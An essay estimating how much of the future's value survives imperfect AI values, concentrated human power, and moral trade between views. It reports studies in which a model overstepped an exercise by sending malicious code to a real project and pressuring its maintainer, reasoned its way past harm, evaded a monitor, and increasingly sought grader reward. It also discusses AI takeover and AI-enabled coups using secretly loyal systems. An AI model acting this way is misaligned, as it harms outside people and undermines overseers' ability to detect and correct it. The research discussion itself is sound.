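### An AI that is partly utilitarian

An AI might also have the right values along with some others. If it cared partly about creating wellbeing and partly about something useless, then by utilitarian standards it might achieve half or a quarter as much as a fully utilitarian AI, rather than a billionth.

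The online post *On the fragility of values* gives a simple version of this argument. Let U be the correct measure of value and W some other goal, and suppose the AI maximizes U + W. If W can never change by more than one unit, the AI will never give up more than one unit of U to increase it. So if the best feasible future is worth 100 units of U, the AI's future is worth at least 99, or 0.99 on the scale that defines F. The post concludes that values are fragile when people try to define them but fairly robust once defined.

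If W has no limit, the result depends on the shape of both goals. Suppose the AI puts a share x of all resources into wellbeing and the rest into paperclips, and let w be the weight it gives to wellbeing:

- If both goals have diminishing returns, so that the AI maximizes w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x), the best choice is x = w. An AI with a weight of 0.25 on wellbeing spends a quarter of its resources on it, and on a linear view the future is worth 0.25.
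- If both goals are linear, so that the AI maximizes wx + (1 − w)(1 − x), it puts everything into whichever goal has the larger weight. With w = 0.51 the future is worth 1, and with w = 0.49 it is worth nothing.

If one of two goals has diminishing returns and the other is linear, the linear goal eventually gets nearly all the resources, as moral spending does in MacAskill and Assadi's model of great wealth. This would be wonderful if the linear goal were wellbeing and terrible if it were paperclips.

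In the linear case, the future can still keep much of its value if the AI's two goals don't compete much. Suppose the second goal is mathematical discovery and w is 0.4, so the AI values unconscious theorem-provers at 0.6 per unit of resources and pure bliss at 0.4. Suppose it could also build happy mathematicians that achieve half as much bliss as pure bliss would and 80% as much mathematics as the theorem-provers. It values these at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, so it builds them everywhere, and the future is worth 0.5 to a hedonist.

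A reader of *On the fragility of values* made the related point that things nobody aims for can still exist in large amounts. People today emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, though that isn't their goal. An AI might likewise create conscious, curious minds because they were useful. But the most efficient way to do a job may involve no consciousness, or may involve suffering, so relying on the usefulness of such minds is a weaker safeguard than having an AI that cares about them.

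The argument about partly utilitarian AI is convincing if the AI genuinely cares about wellbeing, has a roughly correct idea of what wellbeing is, and doesn't have a linear goal that completely overrides this concern. These conditions are substantial, but much easier to achieve than a perfect match with human values.

Dividing control among several imperfect AIs would make a complete loss less likely without necessarily raising F. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of having good values and otherwise produces nothing of value. On a linear view, F is 0.1 whether one AI controls everything or ten AIs have equal shares. But if the ten AIs' values are independent, the chance of getting nothing falls from 90% to about 35%.

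### How hard the AI optimizes, and whether people can correct it

In the website example, the AI did most of the damage by pushing its goal to the limit. If it had stopped with revenue and engagement at 6 each, diversity and wellbeing would have been about 3.7 each, and the true value would have been 19.5 out of 20. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimization to reduce the harm from badly specified goals.

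Grace doubts that advanced AI has to optimize relentlessly. Perfect maximization is computationally impossible, and a system can be very good at making a supermarket chain profitable without trying to take over the world for that purpose. Customers would often prefer such a system, because an AI that pursues its goal by every possible means is hard to use safely. This is a plausible account of many AI products, but it is less reassuring about the distant future, because ambitious systems would have more reason than modest ones to claim unused galaxies. On a linear view, a modest AI that left most of space alone would also achieve little unless someone else used the rest well.

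Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that correction can make an incomplete goal safe. In one version of their model, people observe the world at regular intervals and can switch the AI off or give it a new goal, choosing the attributes where a given amount of resources would currently do the most good. In the website example, people tell the AI to raise revenue and engagement, then stop it when all four attributes reach 5. The result is 20 instead of 14.1.

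This version assumes that the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an AI that leaves every attribute outside its current goal unchanged. Combining this restraint with regular correction leads to the best possible state, given some further assumptions about the shape of the person's preferences and the limits on resources. But they note that it is very hard to keep an AI from having side effects on a large and unknown set of things.

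A small error in an AI's values would be much harder to correct once probes had left for other galaxies, and a contented civilization might never look for it. Such an error is therefore most dangerous if people hand over control before they have had time to find it.

### What models do when a value gets in the way

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a serious failure by one of the company's current models, Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave the model a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code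 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Mythos 5 had stated that the maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had simply been misinformed. They took a summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the attack.

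After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that real people would be harmed.

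Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably in favor of finishing the task. In a separate investigation of other incidents, Anthropic found a similar bias and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

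Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. The low rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is uncertain too, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fake.

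This behavior looks more like giving a value too little weight than lacking it. The models could tell that the attack was harmful, and an explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs. But a model can recognize that people object to something without caring about it, and these experiments can't show how much the models cared.

### What training rewards

An AI may also behave well for the wrong reason. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks scored by an automated grader. A model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one that aims for a high score whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

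Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that cared only about the leadership's wishes would break the promise more often after training on the second set, and one that cared only about its score would do so more often after training on the first.

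They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In another experiment, teaching a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

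The results cover only a few models on coding-related tasks, and Højmark and colleagues don't claim they apply elsewhere. Their results are still a problem for Grace's hope that more data will bring an AI's values closer to human ones. More examples of good behavior don't help if a model whose only goal is a high score would produce the same behavior. Such a model might seem to have nearly perfect values while a grader was present, but without one, its goal would give it no reason to do what people intended.

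*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how training could spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In a small simulated model, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common if it tended to occur alongside high-quality actions, and less common if it tended to accompany low-quality ones.

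Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and those answers get an average reward of 0.6 while the rest get 0.5. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its average reward, the flattering share rises to 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 55% after one round. This happens whether the flattery caused the higher reward or only happened to appear in better answers.

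In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking will spread as training expands, because trying to please the grader works on many tasks.

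### From coding tasks to galaxies

These findings are useful for judging whether current models are safe to use, but they are very weak evidence about F. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it. A model could do that perfectly and still be wrong about which minds are conscious or what makes a life good, while a model that cheats on every coding test could still fill a galaxy with happy people if it controlled one. Similarly, a person's honesty at work is weak evidence of which theory of population ethics they would choose.

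None of the experiments tested what a model would do with resources it controlled freely. The models had a narrow task and a limited number of steps, and some suspected they were being tested. The systems that might one day control large parts of space will have been trained differently, perhaps using methods designed by earlier AIs, and may have reflected on their goals for a long time. So neither Mythos 5's 60% nor Opus 5.5's 0% can be converted into a probability that future AI will waste the universe.

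The evidence is more relevant to whether people could correct a near miss. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete goal is safe only if people can see what the AI has done and change its goal in time. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems probably would not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A model that seeks reward can also pass tests of its values by working out what the testers want. If later systems' errors escape detection in the same ways, people could hand control of the future to an AI with the wrong goals before they had a real chance to correct them.

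## How much is lost if a small group controls aligned AI

Suppose developers avoid these errors and build AI that does exactly what its controllers want. The value of the future then depends on who the controllers are. If there are only a few, their personalities could determine how civilization uses all the resources it can reach.

### How a few people could end up in control

A small group could gain control without a coup. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that if AI progress is fast enough, whichever company, country or alliance builds superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government. Its board would decide whose instructions the AI follows, and the AI might soon do more than 99% of the economy's work.

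Someone could also seize power deliberately. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, says the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In his Effective Altruism Forum post *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson adds that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the country with the most advanced AI and expand from there.

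People who stage coups today need a lot of help. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that was so unpopular it handed power back to a more democratic one. A ruler with capable enough AI could replace uncooperative officials, workers and soldiers with machines, and might not even need most of the army. Davidson thinks it would be enough for a tenth of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person, provided the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

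### Why a small group might use its power well

People who seize power might behave better afterward than their rise would suggest. Selfish people often mistreat others to get ahead, but someone who already rules the world and can have almost anything has much less to gain by doing so. If the ruler's selfish wants level off as their resources grow, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they use most of those resources. A ruler who kept a thousand galaxies for private use would take only one 20-millionth of the galaxies within reach.

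Superhuman advisers could help this ruler work out what to do with the rest. Some readers of Forethought's drafts trusted even a dictator to find and pursue the good, and they would presumably put F fairly high under a dictatorship.

A single ruler could also prevent some kinds of waste. Forethought warns that even if nearly everyone had the right values, competition could produce a future that nobody chose, because evolutionary pressures would determine the outcome. A single ruler could stop that competition, and would have no rival on Earth to make value-destroying threats.

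But under a dictator, the outcome depends on one person. Suppose that, on a linear view, the best use of resources is far better than the alternatives, and the dictator puts everything into one project. Then F is roughly the probability that the dictator comes to want the best future. Advice and wealth would do little to raise that probability unless the dictator already had some interest in doing good.

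### Why it might go badly

The people who get this much power are unlikely to be typical. Davidson expects people to be more willing to take over if they have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism (manipulativeness) and psychopathy.

Some members of the group might want to do harm. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could survive even a very long period of moral reflection. A sadist enjoys other people's suffering for its own sake. A fanatic may think it is right to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count everyone outside the faith as a wrongdoer, which could mean most of humanity. Great wealth would not prevent this harm, because these people would spend it on what they value.

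Even a few such rulers could greatly affect the average. Suppose that one ruler in ten would create a future worth 1, one in twenty would create a future worth −1, and the rest would achieve almost nothing. F is then 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. If bad things count twice as much as good ones, F falls to zero.

Rulers who mean well could still settle on the wrong goals, and nobody could correct them. They would not have to defend their views in public or worry about strikes and elections. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people in power might at first want to keep it for only ten years, to get through a dangerous period. They might then extend their rule by 50 years, and later by 100. With AI to enforce their rule, this could continue indefinitely. Their early choices about whom to trust and which questions to leave open could shape everything that came later.

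### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (first posted in January 2025), Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a small group of people.

Davidson begins by comparing the average person with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers can watch an AI much more closely during training and try to reward only good behavior. Davidson thought the AI models of early 2025 were nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people, and he expected future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human.

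But the humans and AIs that take over aren't a random sample. If an AI seizes power, its training has probably failed in some important way. Davidson also thinks we know much less about what future AIs will value than about what people value, so the values of AIs that take over could be much worse than those of the average AI.

A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose we score the values of people and AIs, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3.

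| Who takes over | Average human score | Average AI score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anyone, at random | 0 | 1 |
| Only those whose values score below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Those most willing to break rules, if this is weakly linked to bad values | −0.5 | −0.1 |

In the second row, the wider spread of AI values makes the AI worse, although its average started out better. Davidson considers this picture but partly rejects it. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and less on what they ultimately want. An AI could fail to learn that respect and still have fairly good goals.

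The third row represents this possibility. It uses the same proportions of people and AIs as the second row (about 16% and 25%), but selects them for willingness to break rules, which has a correlation of 0.3 with bad values. In this row, the AI is slightly better. If the correlation were above about 0.44 for both humans and AIs, the human would be better again. The correlation could also be stronger for humans than for AIs, as Davidson's worry about the dark triad suggests, and that would favor the AI.

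Davidson gives two further reasons to fear a human ruler more than an AI. First, humans can be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with alien goals would have no reason to torture anyone for its own sake, and developers would try not to encourage cruelty. Second, an AI able to take over would be extremely competent, so it might avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats and binding commitments, which Davidson considers a very big advantage. But a human ruler with aligned superintelligence would have excellent advice, so the difference in competence matters only if the ruler ignores it.

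### Replies to Davidson

One reply is that AIs might care about things with no value, whereas most human rulers would want at least some happiness, love and friendship to exist. AI systems have often learned goals that their trainers did not intend, and those goals need not make sense to humans. Davidson doubts that AI goals would be so alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and AIs learn, so an AI would probably care about something people could recognize. But an AI with a recognizable goal could still waste most of the universe. For example, people understand the goal of finishing a task on time, but a civilization that cared only about that would achieve very little.

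Another reply is that a human ruler is much less likely to kill everyone. As long as people are alive, a later ruler could improve things. This is a strong reason to prefer human rule if power might change hands again, but a weaker one if the ruler never dies and has AIs for workers and companions, because then the ruler might have little use for other people and no successor.

The premise that AI models are kind has also become harder to accept since early 2025. Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside targets during cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training continued. Davidson anticipated part of this problem. He warned that future models would get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success, which could teach them to make steady progress and avoid anything the task doesn't require, with less emphasis on being helpful and honest.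 The later results fit that warning better than they fit his description of models as "really nice and ethical".

But this evidence weakens Davidson's claim about average morality much more than his claim about sadism, because Mythos 5 seems to have done harm in order to finish its task, and there was no sign that it enjoyed the harm or wanted revenge. The evidence is also only about AI, so it makes an AI takeover look worse without making a human dictator look any better.

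### Estimates of F under concentrated power

We can infer little about F from the comparison with AI takeover, since one outcome can be better than another while both are worth almost nothing. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of F for a future under one ruler, a small council or a single state. Davidson said on AXRP that AI-enabled coups are probably the second most important risk from advanced AI, after AI takeover. His ranking combines how likely a coup is with how bad it would be, so it can't be converted into a value for F. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the worst distribution of power would be one person holding all of it, but he didn't give a number either.

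His overall estimate of 5–10% is compatible with a wide range of values for F under concentrated power. Suppose F is 0.07 across all surviving futures, a small group ends up in control in 30% of them, and no future is worse than extinction. F under concentrated power could then be anywhere from 0, if all the value comes from the other futures, to 0.07 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.23, if the others are worth nothing. A coup this century that permanently fixed the future's value near zero wouldn't lower F, because it would count as non-survival under Forethought's 0.1-point rule.

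A reader in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* considered what would follow if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On one interpretation, human rule would lose 10% of the future's value and AI rule almost all of it. A human takeover that prevented a later AI takeover would then be good on balance if the risk of AI takeover was above 10%. At a 20% risk, for example, the expected value of waiting is 80% of what civilization would achieve if nobody took over, compared with 90% for the human takeover.

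The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which was a supposition rather than an estimate. If human rule lost 90% of the value, the risk of AI takeover would have to be above 90%. The loss is also relative to what civilization would otherwise achieve. If F would be 0.07 without any takeover, losing a tenth of that under a ruler would leave 0.063, still a very low score.

Others in the discussion were less sure that a coup would prevent an AI takeover. If AIs helped someone seize a country and then gave that person the power, alignment was probably going well, so an AI takeover may have been unlikely anyway. In that case the coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. The plotters might also make an AI takeover more likely by training AIs to hide their loyalties and pass safety audits, since misaligned AIs could use the same skills against them.

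### The chance that someone has the right values

Forethought regards concentrated power as an obstacle partly because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would, after reflection, act on the best values, and that a group of n people consists of random draws from the whole population. The chance that it includes at least one such person is

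1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For a group of 10 this is about 1%, and for a group of 1,000 it is about 63%. But having such a person in the group may not be enough. The next table assumes that members divide all resources equally and don't trade, and that the other members' shares produce nothing of value. The last column assumes a bounded view on which even a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the resources, used well, produces a future worth 0.8.

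| Group size | Chance of including someone with the best values | F on a linear view | F if a small share is enough |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.001 | 0.80 |

On the linear view, a larger group doesn't raise F, because the people with the best values control a thousandth of the resources on average, whatever the group's size. Enlarging the group only replaces a tiny chance of an excellent future with a near certainty of a mostly wasted one. On the bounded view, a larger group raises F greatly, provided the other members don't use their shares to create something terrible.

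The group's rules also matter. If ten people decided everything by majority vote, at least six would need to have the best values for those values to win, and the chance of that is about two in ten million billion. The chance that a single random ruler would have the best values is much higher, at one in 1,000. A minority in the group can still influence decisions by persuading the others or making deals with them, but being in the group doesn't guarantee any influence.

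Real ruling groups are not chosen at random either. If the traits that help people get power make those with the best values ten times rarer, at one in 10,000, the chance that a group of 1,000 includes at least one of them falls from 63% to about 10%. If a ruler fills the other 999 places with people who share the ruler's outlook, the chance falls to roughly that for one person.

Selection could also favor people with better values. An AI-based takeover might depend less on political maneuvering than past coups did, and more on technical foresight. Soares expects people who solve alignment to be unusually careful. If the best values were ten times as common among the people who built superintelligence, a council of 10 of them would also have about a 10% chance of including someone who held those values. It is unclear whether the heads of AI projects have better values than average, and their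 skill at building AI is weak evidence about how they would use a galaxy's resources.

### One ruler, a council and a democracy

A council has some advantages over a single ruler. Its members can argue with each other, and one cruel or deluded person may not be able to do whatever they like. But the members have to be independent for this to work. If one of them controls the AI that runs the police and the army, the others can give advice but can't overrule that person.

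Control by a democratic state is a larger improvement, because millions of voters hold a much wider range of values. But it still excludes most people. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that if one government controls the decisive AI, people in other countries have no say even if there is never a coup. Within the country, the majority could outlaw things that only a minority values.

The state might also become autocratic. MacAskill argues that this could well happen even in democratic countries once the economy and the army no longer need human labor. Davidson described on the AXRP podcast how it could happen in the United States. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and would be very reluctant to help a president stage a coup. If robots replaced them, it might be legal to program the robots simply to obey the commander in chief, and during a crisis with China a president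 could present this as the normal chain of command.

For this reason, MacAskill would prefer a group of democracies to develop superintelligence together. Robert Wiblin, summarizing a later interview, reports MacAskill's view that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to all do so. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The real chance would be higher, because the same technology would put pressure on all five at once. Several governments writing the AI's constitution together would also be less likely to make it loyal to one head of state.

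A wider distribution of power could improve the future even if nobody became more generous. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with a world where people can spend a total of $100 trillion on basic comforts, simulations of themselves, or something everyone values for moral reasons, such as flourishing new civilizations. Each person values a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

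If one person owns everything, they spend $400 on comforts and the rest on simulations of themselves. If 10 billion people have equal shares and can agree on a joint plan, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good, because each person who gives up a dollar gets $10 billion of it in return. A council of ten that divided the same wealth would behave like the single owner, because each member would get only $10 of the shared good for each dollar they gave up. They would cooperate only if they valued a dollar spent on their own simulations less than ten times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. A democracy with 200 million equal owners would not fund the shared good in this example either, but it would if they valued their own simulations only a few million times as much, which Forethought considers quite plausible.

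These results depend on the form of people's preferences. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, as much of today's behavior suggests, making the shared good effectively cheaper doesn't make them spend more on it. With some other preferences, spreading wealth more widely can reduce spending on the shared good. In Forethought's example, 10 billion people who can't coordinate spend nothing on it, just like the dictator.

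## How much trade between moral views could recover

People with the best values may own only a thousandth of the world's resources, but they could still secure more than a thousandth of the achievable value by offering other owners something those owners want more than the resources they give up. If enough such deals are possible, F could be high even though few people care about the best future.

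Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between moral views could work even if only a tiny minority holds the right values, as long as that minority is at least about one person in a million, or some 8,000 people today. Trade gives people more of what they already want, so it does little to produce a kind of value that nobody wants.

### How moral trade works

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible only because the parties have different moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither would have made the change without the deal, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

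Even people with opposing moral views can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both may prefer to send the money to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's charity is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the two opposing donations as equivalent to a $500 donation to their own side, whereas the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam. Each should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

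Moral trade is rare today, partly because it takes so much trust. Paul can't easily check that Victoria is still donating, and he can't know whether she would have donated anyway. Contracts can help with the first problem but not the second. Someone might also start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade, without which humans might do little more than survive.

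### Dividing the galaxies

The gains could be much larger in space, because people's demands for it differ so much. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people would be satisfied with common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. The majority would get a world it considers nearly ideal, and the utilitarians would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion, so the future would be worth almost exactly 1 on their view too. If the utilitarians had started with 1% of the galaxies and hadn't traded, the future would have been worth about 0.01 on their view.

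The utilitarians need something to offer in trade. They could give up their share of the Milky Way, or goods that people can enjoy now instead of in the distant future. They could also accept more risk, for example by trading safer claims to nearby galaxies for claims to galaxies that aliens may already have settled. Most of this bargaining would probably happen before anyone had reached the galaxies being traded.

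Two groups can both gain from trade when they value different resources. For example, they might each own half of nearby space and half of distant space. One group values all of nearby space at 100 and all of distant space at 1, while the other values nearby space at 1 and distant space at 100. Each group's property is worth 50.5 to it. If they swap so that each owns the whole region it prefers, each group's property is worth 100 to it, out of a possible 101.

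*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, extends this idea to a universe arranged in layers. Life on Earth would be much as it is today, but without the atrocities, and more distant regions would contain stranger and stranger minds. Markets or negotiation could lead to this arrangement. War could too, if each side fought hardest for the region it valued most.

Even so, the essay gives this outcome only about a 5% chance, the product of four guesses: a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, a 50% chance that local and cosmic values have similar influence, a 45% chance that people with local values and people with cosmic values still want different resources, and a 30% chance that the arrangement lasts. The third guess is especially uncertain. Someone with modest tastes might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI might then compete for distant galaxies. A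 religious attachment to Mecca or the Ganges seems more likely to stay local.

### Rival uses for the same galaxies

Two groups with linear views would both want the distant galaxies. They might still cooperate by finding a use that both value, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. For example, hedonists who want bliss and objective-list theorists who want wisdom could create beings that are very blissful and very wise. Two views are "resource-compatible" if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both.

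Suppose each group owns half of the galaxies. If they work separately, the future is worth 0.5 on each view. If they fill all the galaxies with beings that achieve 90% of the possible bliss and 90% of the possible wisdom, it is worth 0.9 on both. But if the best available compromise achieves only 40% of each, both groups do better working separately.

A perfect hybrid can at most double the value for two equal groups. Forethought points out in its work on moral public goods that a hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly ideal on 100 different views, which probably doesn't exist. A weaker hybrid could still be worth making. Each of 100 equal groups working alone would achieve 1% of the possible value by its own standard, so all of them would welcome a hybrid that achieved 5% by everyone's standard. But the future would still have lost 95% of its possible value by each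 group's standard.

The best use of matter on each linear view may be so specific that almost any change made to please another group loses most of the value. Groups with similar views can have especially little to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods. Neither can serve both gods at once, and either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist.

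People with linear views can gain much more from trade if they also share a weaker goal. Like the 10 billion equal owners in Forethought's example, they can all benefit by forgoing copies of themselves to fund something everyone values slightly. If a million equal owners each value their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good, each does a thousand times better when they all fund the shared good instead.

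But the shared good may not be the best use of the galaxies. Humans might agree to create happy, humanlike minds even if very different minds could have far better lives. People might also pool resources in smaller groups. Someone who values a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a benefit to the world would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide, because 100 × 1 billion is more than 10 billion.

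### How much the altruists would own

If linear views gain little from trading with each other, F on a linear view depends mainly on how much people with the best values own when that trading begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. The rest of that group would have selfish or ideological desires that are just as hard to satisfy.

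If N is 100, altruists are 1% of the population and 10% of the people with linear preferences. Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth, and people without linear preferences sell their distant galaxies to those who want them. Altruists would be a tenth of the buyers, so they would get about a tenth of the galaxies. If N is 1,000, they would get only about 1%.

If the remaining galaxies produced nothing of value, the future would be worth about 0.1 on the altruists' view with N at 100, and about 0.01 with N at 1,000. The first figure matches the top of MacAskill's 5–10% range, although Forethought doesn't derive that range from the guess. Both figures assume that the altruists agree. If only one in five of them had the best values, the first figure would fall to 0.02.

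The altruists' advantage could be larger or smaller than tenfold. Few people today have ambitions on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could make linear preferences much more common, and selfish people who became very rich might have only their most insatiable desires left to spend money on. If nearly everyone had linear preferences, the advantage would disappear, and altruists who were 1% of the population would get only about 1% of the galaxies.

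The other buyers' galaxies might have some value, though. A hedonist would be glad if an egotist filled a galaxy with blissful copies of himself, and might pay to make the copies even happier. With N at 100, if the nine-tenths of galaxies that altruists didn't own were on average half as good as the best use, the future would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If they were a hundredth as good, it would be worth about 0.11.

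### Value-destroying threats

Bargaining can also make the future worse. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses them for something he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

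Carrying out such threats need not take many resources to do enormous damage. On a linear view, suppose people use a share t of all resources to carry out threats and the rest in the best possible way. If a unit of resources spent on threats does w times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the future is worth

(1 − t) − wt.

With t at 1% and w at 1, the result is 0.98, so the loss is small. With w at 100, it is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. If only a tenth of resources do any good, the future is worth 0.1 − 0.01w, which falls to zero when w is only 10.

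Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people. Forethought adds that cooperation on shared goals may make a group easier to threaten, because a single act can then horrify all its members.

Laws against extortion would help, but existing ones don't rule out every threat of this kind. Someone can threaten to do something that is legal and that most people don't mind, but that the victim finds terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. They also say they have not studied the problem closely. Researchers publish little about it, partly because drawing attention to threats could encourage people to make them.

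### Verdicts for different moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill use these points to judge whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The answer depends on whether value has a ceiling, how heavily bad things weigh against good ones, and whether a bounded view counts the two jointly or separately. The middle column covers the case where people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

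| Moral view | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats | If society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint counting, bad things don't weigh very heavily | Likely | Reached through trade |
| Bounded, joint counting, bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely | Reached through trade |
| Bounded, separate counting, with a floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | Unlikely; worth zero at most | Reached through trade |
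| Bounded, separate counting, with no floor or a much lower one | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | Reached through trade |
| Linear, bad things don't weigh heavily | Uncertain; plausible only if the view is unusually compatible with others | Not reached |
| Linear, bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely | Not reached |

Bounded views do well in the last column because satisfying them takes few resources. If 1,000 groups with different bounded views each wanted 1,000 galaxies, they would need a million in total, or 0.005% of reachable galaxies.

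However, the last column looks too optimistic for views that count good and bad separately. On such a view, a tiny amount of misery can keep the future from being mostly great, and sadists and careless owners of digital minds could cause as much misery as threats could. People who care about this suffering could pay the sadists and owners to stop, but they would have to reach a deal with nearly every one of them.

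### What the deals would require

Trade also requires that people with the right values have something to trade. If a small group controls everything, that group may not include anyone with those values. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how an early agreement between great powers could keep power from becoming so concentrated.

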